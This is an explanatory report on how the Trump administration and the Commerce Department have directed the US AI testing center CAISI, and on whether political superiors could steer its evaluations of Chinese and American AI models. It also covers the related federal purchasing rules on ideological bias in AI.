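# Political direction of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its evaluations of AI models since 2025

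## What CAISI is and how its superiors could influence its findings

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's unit for testing artificial intelligence models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards. CAISI measures what models can do and how easily people can misuse them, and it writes guidance for their developers and testers. Since 2025 the Trump administration has also had it test whether Chinese models repeat the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. With such an assignment, it matters whether a commerce secretary or the White House can decide what CAISI reports as well as what it studies.

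### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

CAISI began as an institute within NIST that the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (*Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). The institute was to develop standards for testing models, work out how to authenticate AI-generated content and give researchers places to study emerging risks, in support of an executive order Biden had signed the same week. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the institute on evaluations of their models.

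In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary under President Trump, turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that Lutnick had acted "under the direction of President Trump" and that the center would stay within NIST. The new name dropped the word "safety", and Lutnick attacked regulation and censorship in his announcement, but much of the institute's work continued. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reported that the unit would keep testing models and writing guidance, with more attention to the commercial promise of AI. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is the title of its official NIST page.

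American companies work with CAISI voluntarily. Developers give it access to their most capable models before release, and it tests them for capabilities that affect national security, mainly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined the arrangement in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) added that the government had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the White House policy document of July 2025. That plan alone gave CAISI seventeen assignments, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruiting notice from December 2025. The notice's list of examples of CAISI's work begins with AI security and includes "measuring foreign political bias in models" much further down.

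Much of CAISI's other work concerns testing methods. It checks whether existing tests are statistically sound and whether one model can reliably grade another's answers, a common shortcut. NIST's list of CAISI publications includes both assessments of particular Chinese models and technical guidance, such as a paper on interpreting test scores statistically. CAISI is also officially responsible for representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That task has little to do with measurement, and it gives CAISI some stake in how well American models do.

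CAISI has no enforcement power. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. Any influence it has comes from its findings and other people's willingness to believe them.

### The chain of command

CAISI exists because of executive branch decisions, first under Biden and then under Trump, and not because of an act of Congress. A president or commerce secretary can therefore rename it, give it new work, replace its head or close it without a vote in Congress, provided they follow the conditions Congress sets on its funding.

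NIST itself does rest on a statute, which sets the line of authority above CAISI. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the president appoints, with the Senate's consent, an under secretary of commerce for standards and technology, who also serves as NIST director. The NIST director must "report directly to the Secretary". The secretary, a cabinet member whom the president also appoints with the Senate's consent, appoints all of NIST's other officers and employees, including the head of CAISI. CAISI's director therefore answers to the NIST director, who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president.

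None of these provisions sets a term of office or limits the grounds for dismissal. Under American law, whoever appoints an official can generally also dismiss that official unless a statute says otherwise, and a president can dismiss a cabinet secretary or an under secretary at will. CAISI's director therefore has no legal protection against dismissal by the secretary. Nothing in the statute makes CAISI independent, although an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department".

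In practice, officials have followed CAISI's formal chain of command loosely. The Commerce Department announced in April 2026 that Chris Fall would lead CAISI, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), but Transformer attributes the removal of the previous choice, Collin Burns, to the White House. Fall has since left, and the NIST director is also acting head of CAISI, which removes one level from the chain of command. The chain may be weakening further. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

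In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Until then, the main mention of CAISI in legislation was an appropriation of up to $10 million. Transformer argued that such a law would help insulate CAISI from political influence. It would certainly make CAISI harder to abolish, but a draft of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), has the secretary choose the director, acting through the under secretary, and gives the director no fixed term. The director "may" publish an evaluation "as the Director determines appropriate", and a secretary who can dismiss the director will have some influence over that decision.

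### What goes into a model test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score models. The score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. Some tasks have a single correct answer that a computer can check. Others call for judgement, so someone has to decide who or what grades them.

CAISI tests other models alongside the one it is evaluating, because a score such as 45 per cent of tasks solved means little without a comparison. When the model under study comes from a developer based in the People's Republic of China (a PRC model), the American model that CAISI tests for comparison is the reference model. The choice of reference model matters a great deal, because almost any model looks weak next to the best in the world.

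Several of the Chinese models that CAISI has assessed, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run their trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model responds). CAISI, universities and rival laboratories can all test these models without the developer's permission, so outsiders can check CAISI's work. They cannot do this when a company shares an unreleased model with CAISI in confidence.

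### Five points of influence

A superior can influence an evaluation at five points: the choice of question, the design of the test, the result, the presentation and the release. An invented case shows how these differ. Suppose a Chinese company publishes an open-weight model, Heron, and CAISI measures how well it finds security holes in software. The benchmark consists of 200 small programs, each with one known flaw. Heron finds the flaw in 90 of them (45 per cent), and the American reference model, Osprey, finds it in 96 (48 per cent). A difference of six programs out of 200 could easily be due to chance.

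**Choice of question** covers what CAISI sets out to learn, and about which models. For example, CAISI's staff might propose studying which models, from any country, would most help a criminal hacker, but the secretary's office might instead order a study of how far Heron trails American models. Even if that study were accurate, it would leave out the danger that Osprey poses.

**Design of the test** includes the tasks, the reference model, the number of attempts each model gets and the grading method. Suppose an official suggests dropping the 50 programs in one programming language, saying that federal offices hardly use it. Heron is strong in that language and had found 45 of those flaws, while Osprey had found 30. On the remaining 150 programs, Heron scores 30 per cent and Osprey 44. The change widens Osprey's lead from 3 points to 14, even though every figure is accurate and the official's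 reason sounds reasonable.

**Result** means the finding, which a superior could change after the models have done the tasks. For example, the superior could have staff report that Heron scored 35 per cent when it scored 45, or tell the graders to count Heron's doubtful answers as failures and Osprey's as successes.

**Presentation** is the wording, emphasis and publicity around a finding. The report's table correctly gives 45 and 48 per cent, but the press release is headlined "Chinese AI lags behind American models", and far more people read the headline than the table.

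**Release** is the decision whether and when to publish. If Heron had come out ahead, the department could have withheld the report. It could also delay a report it liked until the week Congress votes on a ban on Chinese models.

### Why the question is not the result

A superior who controls only the question risks getting an unwelcome answer. The official who ordered the Heron study wanted to hear that Heron was far behind, but an honest test would have shown that it had almost caught up. Elected officials and their appointees also routinely decide what public agencies study, and nobody thinks a finding is worthless because one of them asked for it. A superior who controls the result avoids the risk, but the finding then has no value because the published number no longer depends on how the model behaved.

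Control over which questions CAISI studies can still mislead readers. Suppose CAISI published ten accurate reports on a weakness in Chinese models and never looked for the same weakness in American ones. A reader would think the weakness was unique to Chinese models, even though no single report contained an error. Detecting the distortion would require looking at the reports together. Control over an evaluation's design is a middle case between choosing the question and changing the result. An official with enough freedom to choose the tasks and the reference model could come close to dictating the result, even if every reported number were accurate.

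### What an outsider can see

When superiors choose what CAISI studies, they usually leave a public trace. For example, the AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship", as quoted in a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Readers can check how findings are presented by comparing a press release with the tables it describes. They can also look for changes in what CAISI publishes. Transformer reported that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and readers can compare that report with NIST's own list, which includes an item on a Chinese model that came out in August. However, a superior can request a study by telephone, and outsiders won't notice that a report is missing if they never knew it existed.

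Influence over a test's design or results is much harder to observe. A published report describes the test that CAISI ran, but seldom the tests it considered and rejected, or who rejected them. Readers also cannot tell from a score whether someone changed it. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether their own tests of the same model agree with CAISI's, and sometimes on what former employees disclose. There may also be no order to discover, because staff who have seen a director leave after four days can guess which findings their superiors would welcome, and may lean towards a design that would produce them without being told to.

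| Point of influence | What would show steering | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | An order that names the target and the suspected fault, while CAISI leaves equally suspect models untested | Studies that CAISI's staff proposed themselves; the same question put to American models |
| Design of the test | Changes of tasks, grading or reference model that lack a stated reason and keep favouring one side; a finding that vanishes under other reasonable designs | A design that CAISI published before testing; established benchmarks from outside the government; the same method from report to report |
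| Result | Outside reruns that differ from CAISI's figures by more than chance or method explains; drafts or testimony that reveal altered numbers | Outside reruns that agree; figures that embarrass the administration |
| Presentation | Headlines or summaries that claim more than the tables support | Summaries that give unwelcome findings and statistical uncertainty their due place |
| Release | Finished reports that stay unpublished when their findings are unwelcome; timing that follows political events | A publication schedule set in advance; prompt release of unwelcome findings |

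Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. A finding that pleases the administration is weak evidence of steering, since an honest test would produce the same finding if it were true. A finding that displeases the administration is much stronger evidence that nobody dictated the result, though it doesn't show who chose the question. A successful rerun of CAISI's test on an open-weight model confirms the numbers but not the fairness of the test's design, because the rerun repeats any bias in that design. Silence from the staff proves little either way. The former officials who spoke to the Associated Press did so anonymously, to avoid repercussions for people still working there.

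## The written instructions of 2025

Between March and July 2025, NIST, the commerce secretary and the White House each put in writing what they wanted from the institute and its outside partners. These documents are the clearest evidence of who chose CAISI's questions, and they also show how far that control went. If an official asks how often a Chinese model repeats party slogans, the tester is free to answer "hardly ever". But an official who orders a bias reduced has already assumed that it exists, and an order to remove a word from a guide leaves the tester nothing to investigate.

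### The partner agreement of March 2025

NIST does part of its AI work with a consortium of outside organisations, which it set up in 2024 alongside the AI Safety Institute. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280 companies, universities and other groups. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. In March 2025 NIST issued a new version of this agreement, and Wired magazine reported the changes.

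Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, relayed Wired's report that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST replaced them with an instruction to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The Australian trade magazine B&T, also drawing on Wired, added that the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. The new agreement dropped that encouragement and the work on tools for tracking misinformation.

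The new wording came from politics. The 2024 Republican platform had promised AI development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing", as quoted by The National (2026), and in January 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Within about a year, a phrase from the party platform had reached a research contract at a measurement agency. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, observed that the president's directive had begun to reach government scientists and their partners, but that such tensions were not new at NIST.

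The deletions removed some questions that were plainly about measurement. Smith, who directs a responsible AI programme at the University of California, Berkeley, gave examples from her own research. When she and her colleagues wrote to ChatGPT in ten varieties of English, its replies to varieties other than standard American and British English were 19 per cent worse for stereotyping and 15 per cent worse for condescension. In a study of image generators, only 16 per cent of the pictures of financial analysts included women, who make up 43.9 per cent of financial analysts in the United States. Other researchers can check figures like these regardless of their views on diversity policy.

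The added phrase is harder to judge because "reducing" ideological bias presupposes that models have it, and neither Smith nor B&T mentions a definition. But the earlier agreement made a similar assumption when it encouraged researchers to fix biases as well as look for them. In their reported wording, neither version requires a measurement to produce a particular result.

It isn't clear whether the change altered anyone's research. NIST reorganised the consortium in May 2026, and one of its six working groups now deals with bias and limitations in generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST's invitation to new members, updated in October 2026, asks for expertise in security vulnerabilities, testing methods, interpretability and economic analysis, among other subjects. The list includes neither the three deleted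 terms nor ideological bias. FedScoop also noted that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments, so outsiders have to infer its work from lists like this one.

### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced CAISI on 3 June and listed its tasks. In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long operated "under the guise of national security", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no example of the censorship, and it is unclear which standards he meant, since the AI Safety Institute had no power to limit anyone.

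CAISI could not test this claim, and Lutnick did not ask it to, but the claim may still have mattered to its staff. A tester who reports that an American model could help someone build a weapon is raising a national security concern, and the secretary had just told the public that such concerns had served as a pretext. Yet Lutnick kept those tests. His statement directs CAISI to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The word "demonstrable" gives staff a reason to pass over dangers that nobody has yet shown in practice, but it does not determine what they find in the remaining areas.

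Two of CAISI's other tasks are routine. The first is to write guidelines for securing AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. The second is to work on test methods and evaluations with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies.

CAISI must also assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. Calling a country an adversary is a political judgement, but the instruction covers U.S. systems too and does not prescribe a conclusion.

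The security task covers only adversaries' systems. It concerns "potential security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" that arise from using them, including possible backdoors, which are hidden functions that someone can trigger later. The words "potential" and "possibility" leave open whether such problems exist, but "malign" judges a motive. The department did not define "malign foreign influence". The examples that follow it, backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior", suggest sabotage or spying, but the phrase could also cover propaganda. A tester can show that a model contains a backdoor, but if a model describes Chinese policy in friendly terms, no test score will establish whether someone intended that or the model picked it up from its training text.

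CAISI's remaining task is advocacy, which includes opposing foreign regulation and working with another part of NIST "to ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". Here Lutnick did set an outcome, but a diplomatic one rather than a laboratory result.

### CAISI's assignments in the AI Action Plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan seven weeks later, on 23 July 2025. Three of Trump's senior officials wrote it: Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office; David Sacks, adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan lists its assignments under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions". CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, stressed that the key ones were only proposals. NIST has treated them as more than proposals, and writes on its website that the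 plan "tasked" it with several actions.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in full in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, names CAISI in seventeen action items. Two are identical, so CAISI has sixteen distinct assignments.

| Kind of work | Assignment | CAISI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | "Evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks", together with their developers | Leads |
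| Technical | Hold meetings "at least twice per year" on how to build evaluations | Leads |
| Technical | "Build, maintain, and update as necessary national security-related AI evaluations" (appears twice) | Shares the work |
| Technical | Publish guidelines for federal agencies "to conduct their own evaluations of AI systems" | Shares the work |
| Technical | Help American developers "actively protect AI innovations from security risks" | Shares the lead |
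| Technical | "Create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" | Shares the lead |
| Technical | Make sure that plans and teams for responding to computer incidents cover AI | Shares the lead |
| Technical | Organise a hackathon to test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities" | Shares the work |
| Technical | "Prioritize the recruitment of leading AI researchers" | One of several agencies |
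| Technical | Advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" | Supports a defence research agency |
| Technical | Set up a centre for sharing "AI-security threat information and intelligence" | Supports Homeland Security |
| Technical | Publish a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies | Gives advice |
| Technical | Revise the government's playbooks for responding to cyberattacks | Security officers are to consult it |
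| Foreign systems | "Prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" | Shares the work |
| Foreign systems | Assess "security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence" from adversaries' AI systems | Leads |
| Speech | Evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | Leads |

By this count, thirteen assignments are technical, two concern foreign systems and one concerns speech. The sorting takes some judgement. Recruitment counts as technical only because the recruits would do technical work, and if "malign foreign influence" includes propaganda, two assignments concern speech.

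The totals understate the political side of the plan, because some assignments carry much more weight than others. In many of the technical ones, CAISI helps another agency or gives advice. It leads only four assignments on its own. One is a series of meetings, and the other three are evaluations of AI models. Two of those evaluations deal with foreign or Chinese systems.

The third evaluation, by contrast, suggests that the administration did not want CAISI to find fault only with China. The plan has CAISI work with the developers of frontier systems (the most capable ones) to look for national security risks in them, and the White House expected to find such risks in American models. It reasoned that, because the United States leads in AI, dangers in those models are probably "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On security, then, the plan has CAISI examine both American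 and foreign models, without specifying what it should find.

The item on adversaries' systems repeats much of Lutnick's June statement almost word for word. It adds a setting, "critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the American economy", and includes the comparison of American and foreign capabilities in the same evaluations. The assignment about speech was the clearest addition to CAISI's work on foreign systems.

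### The task on Communist Party talking points

This assignment appears in a part of the plan titled "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". The Commerce Department, through CAISI, is to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations of frontier models from the People's ...".

Taken literally, this instruction allows CAISI to report that a model agrees with nearly all the party's positions or with hardly any. There are also good reasons to check. The Chinese government censors what its citizens read and write online, which may affect models from Chinese companies, and people who use those models elsewhere might want to know about the effects.

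The wording rests on some assumptions, though. Someone has to decide what counts as a talking point before measuring agreement with it, and a party's talking points can include statements that are true or that many people outside the party accept. The assignment also doesn't require a comparison with an American model.

In the plan, "as appropriate" applies only to publishing, so CAISI is to do the research in any case. The plan does not specify who decides whether to publish it, or by what criteria. The House bill of 2026 at least gives that decision to CAISI's director.

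The rest of the plan gives some reason for caution about reading "as appropriate" as permission to publish only the reports that make Chinese models look bad. The phrase occurs at least four more times, for example in passages about who should build automated laboratories and which officials to consult after a cyberattack. It is a stock phrase in government documents and may have been included without any thought. An agency also needs some freedom to hold back a study that turned out badly or that contains sensitive details.

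The phrase leaves the release of findings to someone's discretion. Even so, the evaluations of Chinese models' politics are the only evaluations of particular models that the plan mentions publishing. It does not mention publication when it has CAISI test models for national security risks or examine adversaries' systems for backdoors. The difference may be innocent, since there is good reason to keep secret a test of whether a model can help make a chemical weapon. But if CAISI published only the evaluations that the plan mentions publishing, the public would read about propaganda in Chinese models and might never learn about dangers in American ones.

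### The order to revise the AI Risk Management Framework

In the same list, the White House instructed NIST to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST published the framework, a voluntary guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems, in January 2023.

In this instruction, the White House decided what the framework should leave out, without asking NIST to review whether misinformation is a risk of AI or whether a diverse workforce helps an organisation notice problems. In a 2020 law, Congress had directed NIST to develop the framework, and NIST had consulted widely, with three workshops and two drafts open to public comment, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). The Action Plan settled part of the new text before any such consultation.

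The White House also seems to have been wrong about what the framework contains. CSET pointed out that it "does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation", so NIST has nothing to delete on that subject. The framework does mention diversity in the part labeled "Govern 3", which opens with workforce diversity and equity. The summary lists "the environment, and the planet" among the things that AI can harm, and NIST would have to decide whether that counts as a reference to climate change. The mistake about misinformation suggests that the drafters relied on a general idea of what such a document would contain and didn't check this one closely.

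More than a year later, NIST had not released a revised text. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offered the 2023 version for download in June 2026, and in August its website still carried a notice that a new version was "in progress". The notice repeats the White House's instruction and names the Action Plan as its source. Critics such as Truthout had warned in 2025 that removing the references would make biased AI systems more likely.

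There is no public explanation for the delay. Staff may be deliberately working slowly, or other work may have taken priority. Meanwhile, NIST has kept adding to the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a supplement on "trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure". "Trustworthy" is a word from the Biden years that NIST had by then removed from its description of the consortium.

Of all the instructions of 2025, this one comes closest to dictating a result, but it is limited evidence about CAISI. The White House addressed it to NIST as a whole, and a different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, leads work on the framework. The framework is also a guide, not a report of measurements, so removing a passage from it does not falsify a test score. The instruction does show that the White House was willing to prescribe the wording of a technical document from the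 agency that houses CAISI.

### Priorities and prejudgement

An elected government is entitled to set priorities for its agencies, and this one had campaigned on changing AI policy. The platform that promised AI "rooted in free speech" also promised to repeal Biden's executive order, so voters had some notice. The AI Safety Institute also began with a president's instructions, and those did not make its agenda neutral or complete. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, getting the concerns of academics and civil society into NIST's work under Biden's order had been "an uphill battle", and the results often dealt inadequately with bias and discrimination. If presidential direction were enough to discredit an institute's findings, it would also discredit the findings from before 2025.

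Many policy researchers also liked what the White House asked for. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's evaluations of national security risks, CAISI's role in setting standards, and the proposals for improving the science of testing. Bullock thought that equipping the government to guard against these security risks "should be a bipartisan priority". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation also praised the plan's testing and transparency work. CSET described the early reaction as largely positive, perhaps because the White House had adopted so many ideas from the more than 10,000 responses to its request for comments.

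That welcome was mainly for the security and testing work. None of Bullock's ten highlights concerns party talking points or the deletions from the framework. Support for the whole plan is therefore weak evidence that its speech provisions were wise.

The case against those provisions starts with the White House's decision to name one country and one ideology. Governments of many kinds, companies and political movements would all like AI models to repeat their views. If CAISI looks for only one set of views, in models from only one country, even accurate reports will make political slant look like a Chinese problem.

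A supporter and a critic of the administration's approach agree that the administration wanted American companies to win, which gave CAISI's superiors a stake in how Chinese models scored. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, which supported the plan, described beating China in AI as the administration's top priority. Carvao (2025) was more critical and saw CAISI's new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

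The assignment on Chinese models is defensible, because it is reasonable to look first where a problem seems most likely. That defence weakens the longer nobody examines other models. CAISI could answer much of the objection by putting the same questions to American models and publishing the scores side by side, which no instruction of 2025 forbids. The White House was worried about political slant in American models too, but it addressed that through purchasing rules. Under the item just before the one on Chinese models, the government is to buy only from developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" to that effect the same day.

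## The order against ideological bias in federal AI, and CAISI's part in it

The White House made the officials who buy American AI models responsible for checking them for political slant. In an executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump told the head of every federal agency to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". He told the Office of Management and Budget to write the guidance in consultation with the government's procurement chief, its central purchasing agency and the White House science office, but gave no task to NIST or CAISI.

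### The two principles

Under truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. Under ideological neutrality, a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

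That exception weakens the neutrality rule. Trump told OMB to let vendors comply by being open about ideological judgements, for example by disclosing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a user types anything. A company could therefore argue that a model with a declared slant complies. An unintended slant from the training text would not clearly break the ban that applies to developers either, though an agency might still decline to call the model neutral. As with "malign foreign influence", testing a model's answers cannot establish what its developer intended.

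Trump's stated reason for the order was accuracy. He argued that Americans will increasingly learn from AI and that ideology built into a model distorts its output. He gave three examples without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the Pope and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for people of other races. The third example was an answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

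These are real kinds of failure, and a government office has good reason not to pay for them. But they are an odd basis for this order. Two of the three concern pictures, while the order defines a large language model by its natural-language responses, and all three are faults that conservatives complain about. Trump also counted the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, although researchers study both, and a truthful answer about hiring or policing may have to mention them. At the signing, he said more bluntly that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

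The administration's best argument for the order is that it governs purchasing, not regulation, and any customer may turn down a product it considers unreliable. Trump wrote that the federal government should be slow to regulate how privately sold models work, but that as a buyer it had a duty to avoid models that put ideology ahead of accuracy.

### What vendors disclose and who judges it

OMB issued its guidance on 11 December 2025, three weeks after Trump's deadline. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), OMB director Vought told agencies to require compliance with the two principles in every new contract for a language model. They should also add this requirement to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them. Vought repeated Trump's wording of the neutrality principle but left out "such as DEI".

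Agencies must ask each vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The summary document often describes the model's training, known risks and benchmark scores. None of these items has to include a test for political slant.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask the vendor for further documentation. Vought's list includes system prompts, content filters, any training done abroad and any changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, including US states and foreign countries. It also includes the results and method of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". He suggested that chatbots for the public might need this extra documentation, and said that neutrality will probably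 matter less than truthfulness in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

Each agency then decides whether a model complies. Vought set no pass mark and named no central tester, so two agencies could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, that this lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. That is a fair criticism of the memorandum as quality control, but the loose arrangement has an advantage for anyone worried about political control of findings, because no single official can declare a model biased for the whole government.

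Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. It does not apply to national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow it there as far as practicable.

The memorandum also does not govern agencies' development of "metrics, methods, and standards to test and measure AI" for general use. This exclusion matters more for CAISI because it describes much of the center's work, although Vought did not name CAISI. If CAISI designed a general test of political slant, the memorandum would not require it to adopt the order's idea of neutrality.

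### The purchasing clause and its critics

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use, so its standard terms also affect their purchases. In March 2026 it proposed a clause for AI purchases. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further than the president's order by covering every kind of AI system and by banning intentional partisan judgements without the order's exception for those that a user requests or can see. It also let GSA test systems at any time with "its own benchmarks", including for "unsolicited ideological content", without having to reveal its methods.

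GSA rewrote the clause twice after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) found that the June draft no longer mentioned DEI and gave vendors more protection before termination. Jenner & Block, another law firm, noted that the draft was still stricter on neutrality, because vendors now had to ensure compliance rather than just make "commercial efforts".

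| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Ensure that the model follows both principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards factual, objective answers |
| Mention of DEI | Yes, as an ideological dogma | No | The list of principles is gone |
| Government's own tests | May include "unsolicited ideological content"; methods can stay secret | Methods can stay secret unless the government uses them to justify termination | May still include "unsolicited ideological content" |
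| Consequences | Suspension until the vendor fixes the problem; uncapped liability for the cost of removing the system | Written notice before termination; capped liability | Suspension at any time; liability capped at 25 per cent of the affected order |

Vendors were as worried about the tests as about the principles. ACT's *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026), a submission from a trade group for small technology companies, warned that a vendor might learn how the government had judged its model only when termination of its contract was under way. It added that the methods could change with a new administration, or because an official "was unhappy with how a company negotiated". ACT cited the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that the danger was real. It proposed that the government give vendors a fixed, general description of its benchmarks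 when they sign a contract.

ACT also had a technical objection. The June draft barred vendors from intentionally embedding ideological judgements through the choice of training data, but every developer has to choose training data, so the ban, read literally, could cover almost any model. A company that builds on another developer's open-weight model is in an even worse position because it cannot audit that developer's choices. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a similar point from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which said that contractors in such roles "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

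Much of this criticism came from organisations that broadly agreed with the administration's goals. ACT said it shared GSA's aim of promoting American AI. Palantir, a large government contractor, called the proposed clause anti-commercial and contrary to the administration's own priorities, and asked GSA to withdraw it. The R Street Institute, which supported the Action Plan, had urged the White House beforehand to take a light-touch approach and protect "algorithmic free speech". To people with these views, neutrality rules look like the kind of government interference in products that the plan was supposed to reduce. A developer is also unlikely to build a separate model for federal offices, so purchasing terms can shape what the public uses.

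The free-speech objection is that "ideological" could come to mean whatever an official dislikes. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that she supported testing models for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared it could be code for refusing to work with a company over content the government had labelled ideological. The White House had written in its Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, that government policy should not interfere with free speech in AI. The purchasing argument answers part of this objection, since nobody has a right to a federal contract. It is less convincing when the buyer is the federal government, the standard is vague and the test can be kept secret.

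GSA seems to have accepted some of these points. The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and GSA planned to add it to its main schedule of contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared from the clause, as has the ban on embedding partisan judgements, Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the principles if the government asks. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and told Will it showed that the requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter text still left some room for "political weaponization", but less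 than before.

On 20 October, a day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent acquisition officials sample wording for asking vendors about the principles and enforcing them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Tenaglia told them that they had to comply with the White House directives but could adapt the wording to each purchase. The guidance came seven months after OMB's deadline for updated policies. As in OMB's guidance, the officials buying the AI model decide whether it complies, based on the vendor's information.

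### CAISI's agreement with GSA

The government needs someone to build benchmarks if it wants to run its own tests, and on 18 March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding to help GSA with evaluation. GSA had announced its first draft clause twelve days earlier. The timing gives reason to suspect that CAISI was joining the campaign against "woke" AI.

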